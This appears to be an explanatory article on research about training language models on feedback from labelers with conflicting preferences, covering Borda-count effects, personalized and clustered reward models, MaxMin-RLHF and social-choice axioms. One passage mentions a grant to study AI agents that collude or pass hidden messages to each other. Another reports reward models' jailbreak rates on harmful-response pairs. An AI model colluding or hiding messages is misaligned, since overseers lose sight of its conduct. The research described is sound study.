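# Kaiqing Zhang's work on aligning language models to people with conflicting preferences

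## Whose values does a model learn when its labelers disagree?

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. Many people, called labelers, compare pairs of responses to the same request and pick the better one in each pair. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of response they picked. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually assumes that one scoring function can describe what all the labelers want. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* and worked out ways to train language models on feedback from people whose preferences conflict.

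Kaiqing Zhang is the fourth of the paper's five authors. The others, Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, were all at MIT, and the results are joint work. Zhang is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland, College Park, and works on reinforcement learning, game theory and control. A profile from the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS), *Reinforcement Learning Is All a Game for Kaiqing Zhang* (2023), gives the example of self-driving cars that share a road while each pursues its own objective. Labelers who want different things from one chatbot pose a similar problem. Zhang's more recent projects concern language models that act as agents. UMIACS's *Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents* (2025) describes a grant to study whether models that communicate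 with each other start to collude or pass hidden messages, and how to prevent it. Zhang has discussed how agents learn and decide in interviews and talks, but has apparently made no public statement on whose values should govern a model. Any view Zhang holds on that question has to be inferred from the papers, and a modeling assumption in a joint paper is weak evidence of one author's politics.

### From choices to rewards

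In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a function that takes a request and a response and returns a number, the reward. They then adjust the language model to maximize the reward its responses receive, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. The penalty's weight is usually written β.

Labelers supply choices, not numbers, so developers need a formula that links the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

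$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal reward, a labeler picks A half the time. A gap of 2 in A's favor raises that to 88%, and a gap of 6 raises it to 99.8%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards.

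The formula suits one person who sometimes wavers. When developers apply it to a crowd, it treats disagreement between people as if it were wavering too. Suppose that for 60% of people answer A beats answer B by 2 units of reward, and that for the other 40% B beats A by 6. People in the majority pick A 88% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so the pooled share of choices for A is

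$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.53$$

A single reward model fitted to this 53–47 split scores A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. But the average gap across the population is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favors B by ten times that margin.

The reversal happens because the sigmoid is flat at its ends. A person who prefers B by 6 units already picks B nearly every time, so a stronger preference barely changes the choices. If the minority had preferred B by 60 units, A's pooled share would have fallen only from 52.9% to 52.8%. B is not necessarily the right answer, because the average is meaningful only if a unit of reward is worth the same to both groups, which is a substantial assumption. But developers who believed they were maximizing average satisfaction would in this case favor the answer with the lower average.

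### An unchosen voting rule

With more than two responses the outcome has a name. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but never reaches the reward model as input, such as who the labeler is or which instructions the labeler had. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election under that rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed lower on a ballot. For responses, the Borda count amounts to the average probability of winning a comparison:

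$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of possible responses and p(a, b) is the share of pooled comparisons in which a beats b. The reason can be put briefly. At the best fit, the wins that the reward model predicts for each response have to match the wins in the data, and a response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins. So the order of the rewards is the order of the win totals. (The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to take any value.)

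This is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average reward if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every response. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more about some responses than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, with customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers slightly prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need it badly. Pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it has the higher average benefit.

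Giving less weight to the intensity of preferences can also protect people. A rule that gives intensity full weight gives more influence to whoever has the most extreme feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be quite dangerous. They also point out that Borda count, like other voting rules, can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. So the objection to Borda count is more that developers adopt it without deciding to than that it is a bad rule.

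A better fitting procedure could not recover the average from the same data, as the 60/40 example shows. A population in which every person prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same 53–47 split, but there the average favors A. Anyone who sees only the pooled choices cannot tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any learning procedure that works from anonymous comparisons gets the ranking by average reward wrong for at least one population.

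### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is designed to detect hidden context. The reward model returns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one variant, the distribution is a bell curve with a learned mean and variance. In the other, called categorical, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Training uses the probability that a random draw from response A's distribution exceeds one from response B's, so the model can account for a response that splits the labelers by giving it a wide spread. A summary figure, r², measures how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain, and the rest reflects hidden context.

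Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, labelers chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers mixed the halves without marking which half each comparison came from. They gave each reward model pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to trick a chatbot into harmful output. Each pair held one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, for ordinary prompts, it gave the higher score to the response that labelers judged more helpful. The "cautious" versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes responses with a wide spread.

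| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

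Both variants detected the disagreement. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Learning a distribution did not by itself reduce the jailbreak rate, which was higher than the standard model's in both variants. All of the improvement came from caution, which left helpfulness accuracy about two points below the standard model's. The disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the results don't show whether the method does as well when people with different values answer the same question. The method also cannot get around the impossibility result, because it works from the same anonymous comparisons.

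### One model for several types of people

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a single model that has to serve everybody. They sort people into types, each with its own reward function, and argue that the model should maximize the average reward across types. People's choices reveal only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice. A sensible way of combining rewards should therefore rank the responses identically before and after the constant is added. Under mild assumptions, only weighted sums do this, and equal weight per person is the natural choice among them.

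Standard training misses this target. Shirali and colleagues focus mainly on direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. They show that DPO also follows the Borda count. One of their examples has three equally common types of reader. The first strongly wants long summaries, the second strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. DPO ranks medium length first, even though it has the lowest average reward. The outcome also depends on which alternatives the developers include in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues tested this with a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. A modest change in the mix of alternatives changed which answer the Borda count ranked first.

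Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of choice, then show that a partial correction becomes possible once developers know that two comparisons came from the same person. If every type of labeler judges every pair, training can reach the right model exactly, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can use the discarded pairs. Using them requires training separate reward models, which takes more computing and storage.

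### Three kinds of pluralism

All of this assumes that the model should learn one ranking of responses. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) question that goal. They call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives, and define three ways a model could do so.

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If a user asked whether to move an aging parent into a care home, the model would set out the positions that sizable groups of people hold. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

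A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. If told to judge a dilemma as a Kantian would, it gives a Kantian answer rather than a vaguely moral one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, counts personalization as steering toward one user's values. Steering can easily produce caricatures of the groups a model is supposed to represent. Evidence of steering is also easy to overrate, because a model whose answers change with the specified group may still represent that group badly, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

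A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of Japanese adults would pick an option, the model should pick it in about 30% of runs. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey before paying for real respondents needs this kind of model. However, it will also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

A single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions at once, and Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that each is desirable in every setting. For example, a customer support bot would be useless if it chose its answers at random in proportion to public opinion.

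They argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that current alignment methods may reduce distributional pluralism because of their training objectives. A language model is first trained on large amounts of text, where it is rewarded for predicting each continuation as often as it occurs. This moves it toward the distribution of views among the writers, but RLHF's objective does not. In the 60/40 example, the labelers' own choices split 53–47, which gives a fitted gap of 0.12. A model that starts out giving A and B equally often and is trained on that gap ends up giving A about three times in four with a penalty weight β of 0.1, and almost always with β at 0.02.

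As evidence, Sorensen and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that aligned models matched the answers of US survey respondents less well than the same models did before alignment. Sorensen and colleagues also compared the answers of models and people to multiple-choice questions from an international opinion survey and a personality inventory. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For US respondents, alignment raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. In GPT-3 the distance rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on the personality questions it fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the researchers could not confirm that they were comparing the right pair of GPT-3 models.

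The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26. Even before alignment, every model tested was further than that from the American public, and in most cases alignment widened the gap. The models all date from early 2024 or before, and Sorensen and colleagues call for larger tests in more domains. A model can lose distributional pluralism without losing the other kinds. The 2026 review mentions a view that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational answers tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF itself to train a small model to give several perspectives.

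Park and colleagues propose two alternatives to using a single reward model, which hides disagreements among labelers. One learns a separate reward model for each person or group, and the other keeps a single language model but combines people's preferences using an explicit rule.

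## Could each person or group have a model of their own?

A developer who knows which labeler made each choice could fit a separate reward model to each labeler. Each model would then describe only one person, so it would not obscure disagreements between people. But training a reward model from scratch takes far more comparisons than most people will ever make. Park and colleagues reduce the number needed from each person by assuming that people who disagree about responses still judge them by the same properties and differ only in how much weight they give to each.

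### Shared properties, personal weights

Inside a language model, a request and its response become a long list of numbers, called features. Park and colleagues condense the features into k numbers, the representation, which is the same for everybody. Each person also has k weights. The person's reward is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products:

$$r_i(x) = \langle \psi(x), \theta_i \rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \psi_j(x)\,\theta_{ij}$$

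Here x is a request together with a response, ψ(x) is its representation, and θᵢ is the vector of person i's weights.

Suppose the representation has one number for brevity and one for detail, and a short summary scores (3, 1) while a long one scores (1, 3). For a reader with weights (1, 0), the short summary has a reward of 3 and the long one has 1. For a reader with weights (0, 1), the rewards are reversed. In practice, the learned numbers need not match any named property.

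Developers first fit the representation and all the personal vectors together, choosing the values that make everyone's recorded choices most probable. They then train a language model for each person to maximize that person's reward. In the theoretical version, this second step is pessimistic, meaning that each language model is scored by the least favorable of the reward functions that fit the data well. This keeps training from favoring responses whose reward is overestimated for lack of evidence. For a newcomer, developers keep the representation and estimate only that person's k weights.

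The saving is easiest to see when the representation is a linear function of the features. With d = 4,096 features and N = 1,000 people, separate reward models have Nd = 4,096,000 parameters. With k = 10 shared dimensions, the total is

$$dk + Nk = 40{,}960 + 10{,}000 = 50{,}960$$

and each newcomer adds 10 parameters instead of 4,096. This counts only the reward models. The second step still produces a language model per person, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

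Park and colleagues prove a guarantee about how much reward a person loses by getting the trained model instead of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

$$\text{error}_i \;\lesssim\; C_i\left(\sqrt{\frac{M}{N N_p}} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{N_p}}\right)$$

where N_p is the number of comparisons per person, M grows with the complexity of the representation, and Cᵢ is larger when the comparisons say little about the kind of response the best model would give. The first term shrinks with everybody's data. The second shrinks only with the person's own, so recruiting more labelers eventually stops helping. Someone who had to estimate all 4,096 weights alone would face a term of order √(d/N_p) instead, about 20 times as large, and would need about 410 times as many comparisons to bring it down to the same size.

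The personal term is close to the best possible. Park and colleagues show that for some representations no method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(k/N_p). This is a worst-case result, so particular populations may be easier. It also doesn't show that the pooled term is as small as it could be, and the upper and lower bounds match only when there are enough people to make that term negligible.

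The guarantee also holds only if people differ. If all 1,000 people had the same weights, their choices would reveal only one combination of the ten properties, and the representation would be of little use to a newcomer who cared about a different combination. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the personal vectors spread fairly evenly over all k dimensions. If every vector has length 1 and the spread is perfectly even, the squared weights in each dimension sum to N/k = 100, and the assumption requires even the weakest direction to have at least a fixed fraction of that total. The method can therefore learn from disagreement that ordinary RLHF treats as noise. However, the assumption looks doubtful if only five people in 1,000 care about some property, and those five may be the ones who most need a model of their own.

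### Groups instead of individuals

A less resource-intensive option is to train one reward model for each group of similar people. Park and colleagues' clustering algorithm does this without predefined groups. It searches for the K reward models, and the assignment of people to them, that together make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each person is assigned the model that best predicts their choices.

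The choice of K trades bias against variance. A large group supplies many comparisons, so its reward model has little random error. But the model is a compromise that may suit no member well, and collecting more comparisons won't fix that. A smaller group's model can fit its members better, but it has more random error because it is learned from fewer comparisons. At the extremes, K = 1 is ordinary RLHF and K = N gives each person a separate model. If members of a group still disagree, their shared reward model also has the same fault as ordinary RLHF, on a smaller scale.

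### Tests on Reddit summaries

Park and colleagues tested both algorithms on a public dataset in which labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Each labeler has an ID, so the researchers could pick the five most active and take 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They built reward models from two language models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, and measured how often each reward model scored the labeler's chosen summary higher. The clustering version used two groups.

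With Llama 3, both personalization and clustering beat a single reward model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.006, over three runs). Versions that trained only a final layer on top of the language model did worse than those that also adapted part of the model. The best accuracy was only about 70%. The comparison covers just the first step of the method, without the pessimism, so it doesn't show whether the five labelers would have liked summaries from five personalized models.

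Two later papers used the same dataset. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) applied the clustering algorithm to 21 labelers with a smaller language model. The pooled reward model was right 52.1% of the time, and the models for the two clusters were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, all barely better than guessing. They call the work preliminary. They also give only one figure for the pooled model, so the gain within each cluster is unclear.

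A stronger result comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, who drop the assumption that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same k properties. They start from an existing reward model and add a personal correction to its parameter matrix:

$$\Theta_i = \Theta_i^{\text{init}} + B\,W_i$$

The matrix B is the same for everybody and contains k directions in which the parameters can move. The smaller matrix Wᵢ determines how person i's parameters move along them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 parameter matrix and k = 10, Wᵢ contains 40,960 numbers, far more than the 10 per person in Park and colleagues' linear case but far fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 74.65%, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, it was 66.93% against 66.13%. These gains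 are small, and the greater flexibility weakens the theoretical guarantee, because Liu and colleagues' guarantee includes a bias that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are.

The dataset leaves little room for personalization. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which introduced it, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of training comparisons. The researchers running the project agreed with each other on 73%, which suggests that many of the disagreements were close calls. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), Dong, Hu and colleagues selected the five most active labelers, as Park and colleagues had done, and compared their disagreements with those in two synthetic datasets. P-SOUPS uses simulated users with deliberately opposite tastes, and Personal-LLM uses existing reward models in place of users.

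| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

A single model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time for each of the five real labelers. That is better than any of the personalized models above, although the test sets are not identical. On this dataset, predicting anyone's choice seems to be a bigger difficulty than differences between people.

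The choice of method mattered much more where simulated users strongly disagreed. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods and found performance differences of up to 36%. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and methods that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. This supports sharing data between people with different preferences, but the evidence for large benefits comes from simulated users.

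Results from five people rating summaries cannot show how well the method handles conflicts of value, because the raters could disagree about length or emphasis while sharing the same religion and politics. They also supplied far more data than a typical user would. If a new user made 30 comparisons instead of 5,373, the personal term in Park and colleagues' guarantee would be about 13 times as large.

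### When each person makes one choice

Some users compare only one pair of responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a developer can't work out what types of people there are from such feedback, even with infinitely many users, because very different populations can produce the same pooled choices. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the responses.

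Offering a third option can show whether a population is divided or indifferent. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the population, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. If each person picks a favorite from all three, the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, predicts that 44% will choose A, 12% B and 44% C. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time, so the low share for B reveals the division.

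Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per user, from three or more responses, is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. This requires that the reward be linear in known features, that the responses vary enough, and that what people see not depend on their type. The last condition would often fail in a real chatbot, because users write their own requests.

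The result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, whose labelers each make many comparisons under a known ID. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person identify that person's weights, but more weights require more comparisons, which is another reason to want a short personal vector.

They also propose a softer form of clustering, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group, trains a language model for each group with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. They tested it with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. When users chose among three options instead of two, accuracy for the opposite pair rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. For the third personality it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known did considerably better, at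 71–77%.

Another of their tests comes closer to a conflict of values. Simulated users from four countries each answered 32 international poll questions on subjects such as politics and religion. Compared with a single model, clustering raised accuracy for Britain (from 68.1% to 71.0%) and Pakistan (75.4% to 76.7%) but lowered it for Indonesia (73.2% to 71.5%) and Mexico (75.4% to 74.7%). The researchers drew the answers from national poll results, so a simulated user resembled a country's average more than a person with consistent views.

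### What a personal model should refuse to learn

Unlike other steerable models, a personalized one infers the user's perspective from past choices, so the user never has to describe it. But a reward model can learn to favor dangerous answers as readily as short ones. Dong and colleagues scored personalized reward models on a standard benchmark of chat quality, reasoning and safety, and found declines of up to 20% on the safety and reasoning parts. This happened with the two synthetic datasets but not with the Reddit summaries, which fits the idea that personalization does the least harm, and also helps least, when people mostly agree.

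A developer who offers personal models still has to decide which behaviors users can't change. Fitting a reward to each person doesn't determine those limits, and people with conflicting values may disagree about them.

### Several answers from one model

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, avoid learning anything about individual users. Their model gives k answers to each request, and the user picks one. They measure success by a win rate: the chance that a random user likes at least one of the k answers as much as the single answer of a rival model, or more. They prove that a suitably trained model can guarantee a win rate of

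$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

against every rival, which is 50% with one answer, 80% with four and 90% with nine. No method can guarantee more. If there were a huge number of possible answers and people ranked them completely at random, the rival's answer would be the user's favorite of the k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1).

Asking an ordinary model for more answers doesn't achieve this, because after training it may give the majority's answer almost every time. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, ten copies of A are no better than one for the people who want B. A model that gave each answer half the time would include both in 99.8% of sets of ten answers.

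To preserve this variety, Cai and Zheng train the model in a game between k + 1 copies of itself. A copy wins if the user prefers its answer to all the others. Copies that repeat the majority's favorite compete for the same users, so a copy can gain by giving an answer that suits a neglected group.

The user has to read all k answers, which soon becomes tiresome. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small additional model could choose for the user, but that model would have to learn the user's preferences from the same scarce personal data. Offering a choice also works only when each user can have a different answer. A town that uses a chatbot to write a public notice has to settle on one text, even if its residents would each have picked a different one.

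## If there is only one model, how should conflicting preferences be combined?

Residents who have to share one notice need a rule for turning their separate preferences into a single choice. Park and colleagues first estimate each labeler's reward function, using the shared representation, and then train one language model on a combined reward. For N people, the aggregation rule is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

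where rᵢ is person i's reward for a response and α is a number the developer picks. At α = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses its limit there, the average reward. As α falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward in the group. As α rises toward plus infinity, it approaches the highest.

Suppose draft A of the notice gives three residents rewards of 3, 3 and 0, and draft B gives each of them 1.5.

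| α | Combined reward of A | Combined reward of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (lowest reward) | 0 | 1.5 | B |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | B |
| 0 (average) | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 2.62 | 1.5 | A |
| +∞ (highest reward) | 3 | 1.5 | A |

The choice flips near α = −0.46. More feedback from the residents would give better estimates of their rewards, but it wouldn't show whether −0.4 or −0.5 is the right α. That depends on how much it is acceptable for the third resident to lose so that the other two gain. This is a moral question, and Park and colleagues leave it open.

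Their own test of the rules combined three qualities of Reddit summaries rather than the preferences of people who disagree. They trained reward models on ratings of accuracy, coverage and coherence, and combined the three using five values of α. They report sample outputs but no scores, and the effect of α is hard to see among the models' ordinary mistakes. For example, in one post a mother's loud television woke the writer, but in the summary for α = −1, she woke the writer by watching them play video games.

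### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, commit to helping whichever group the model serves worst. They start with a proof that ordinary RLHF must fail some groups. Pooled training fits an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. If group u has share η, the pooled reward model's parameters φ differ from the group's own parameters φᵤ by at least

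$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \;\geq\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where D limits the size of the features and ε is larger when the group's choices are more unusual. A small group with distinctive preferences therefore gets the worst fit. A second bound shows that the group also loses reward, compared with having a language model of its own. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it rules out less than the name suggests. No single model, including theirs, could match a custom-made one for each of two groups that want opposite things.

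Their method first sorts labelers into groups and fits a reward model to each, much like Park and colleagues' clustering. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning the labelers and refitting the models. The language model π is then trained on the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for differing from the starting model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model toward what that group wants.

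MaxMin-RLHF resembles the α = −∞ rule, but it averages each group's reward over all requests and responses before taking the minimum, whereas Park and colleagues take the minimum for each response separately. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, answer B is the reverse, and a bland answer C is worth 0.4 to both. The α = −∞ rule always gives C. Without the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would give A and B half the time each, for an average of 0.5 per group. Both groups do better with this mix if the question comes up often, but if it comes up only once, as with the town's notice, one group gets nothing.

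Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, with 80% of simulated labelers wanting positive film reviews and 20% wanting short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This conflict is mild because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the labelers. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. For 50 instructions, GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table shows the trained model's win rate for the first and second group in each of three pairs.

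| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's reward models seem to come from equally large groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the advantage is 8 points for one group and at most 3 for the others. With 50 instructions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

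The method may also be weakest when the worst-off group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that such a group's reward model is trained on few comparisons, so MaxMin-RLHF may optimize for a poor estimate of what the group wants. They still optimize for the worst-off group, but learn the groups' rewards through a shared representation, much as Park and colleagues do for individuals. On film reviews, with a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true rewards.

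On math problems, it raised the score from 0.14 to 0.29 with a 5% minority, but MaxMin-RLHF did better with minorities of 15% (0.32 against 0.28) and 20% (0.30 against 0.27). Both tests were also designed so that the groups shared a preference, for short reviews in one test and correct answers in the other. Groups with less in common would probably benefit less.

### Do the axioms choose a rule?

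Park and colleagues defend their family of rules with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. They state that no other rules satisfy all six, apart from rescaled versions that rank responses identically. The first four axioms require that raising one person's reward without lowering anyone else's is an improvement, that everybody counts equally, that small changes in rewards don't cause jumps, and that people who are equally well off under two options don't affect the choice between them. The other two, the Pigou-Dalton principle and translation independence, are more demanding, and neither holds for the whole family.

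In its usual form, the Pigou-Dalton principle favors a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one if it narrows the gap and keeps the total the same. Every rule in the family scores rewards of (1, 1) as 1. Rewards of (2, 0) score 0.57 at α = −1, so that rule ranks the equal pair higher. They score 1 at α = 0, which is a tie, and 1.43 at α = 1, which ranks the unequal pair higher. Only a negative α satisfies the principle.

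Translation independence requires the ranking of options to stay the same when a constant is added to people's rewards. Park and colleagues write the axiom as if each person could receive a different constant. The average is the only one of their rules that satisfies this version, which fits Shirali and colleagues' finding that only weighted sums keep the ranking unchanged under such shifts. The other rules satisfy the axiom only if everyone receives the same constant.

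Taken literally, the axioms leave no rule, because translation independence requires the average and Pigou-Dalton rules it out. If the constant in translation independence has to be the same for everybody, the axioms allow every finite negative α. The lowest-reward rule fails the first axiom because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off. The allowed values of α exclude the average, but they don't determine whether the town should publish draft A or draft B.

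There is also a well-known argument for the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) justifies weighted sums with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group's preferences over uncertain outcomes obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Equal weights give the average, which corresponds to α = 0.

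In the example with answers A, B and C, the α = −∞ rule picks C even though both groups expect more from alternating between A and B. MaxMin-RLHF ranks always giving A and always giving B equally but ranks a mixture of the two higher, which violates the expected-utility axioms. Someone who thinks alternating is fairer than always favoring one group could reasonably reject those axioms rather than MaxMin-RLHF.

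### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Developers could ask people to rank the options instead of using rewards. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Twelve prefer A to B, thirteen prefer B to C, and fifteen prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by majority vote. Three established voting methods each pick a different winner.

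The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and he set two conditions. If everybody prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two, not on how they rank C. With three or more options, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one person's strict preferences.

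Averaging numerical rewards avoids this result. The average respects unanimity, ranks A and B without reference to C, and has no dictator. It can do this because it uses the strength of preferences, which rankings leave out. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. Averaging does require interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's reward can be measured on the same scale as another's.

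For the average, it is enough that a unit of reward is worth the same to everybody. Even that is doubtful here, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of rewards from how consistently people choose. A labeler who clicks carelessly appears to have weak preferences and gets less influence. Every other α also needs a common zero, which comparisons cannot reveal. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, have these rewards:

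| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 |

The lowest-reward rule picks the first answer, because its lowest reward is 0.5 and the second answer's is 0. Adding 5 to both of Ana's rewards keeps the gap between them at 2, so the model predicts the same choices. But the lowest rewards are then 0.5 and 1, so the rule picks the second answer. The average favors the first answer by 0.75 in both cases.

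MaxMin-RLHF has the same problem, because adding a large enough constant to a group's rewards stops that group from ever counting as the worst-off. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference comparisons don't determine this constant, and they rely on the linear form of their reward model to fix it. This makes comparisons between groups well defined, but the linear form is not evidence of which group is really worse off.

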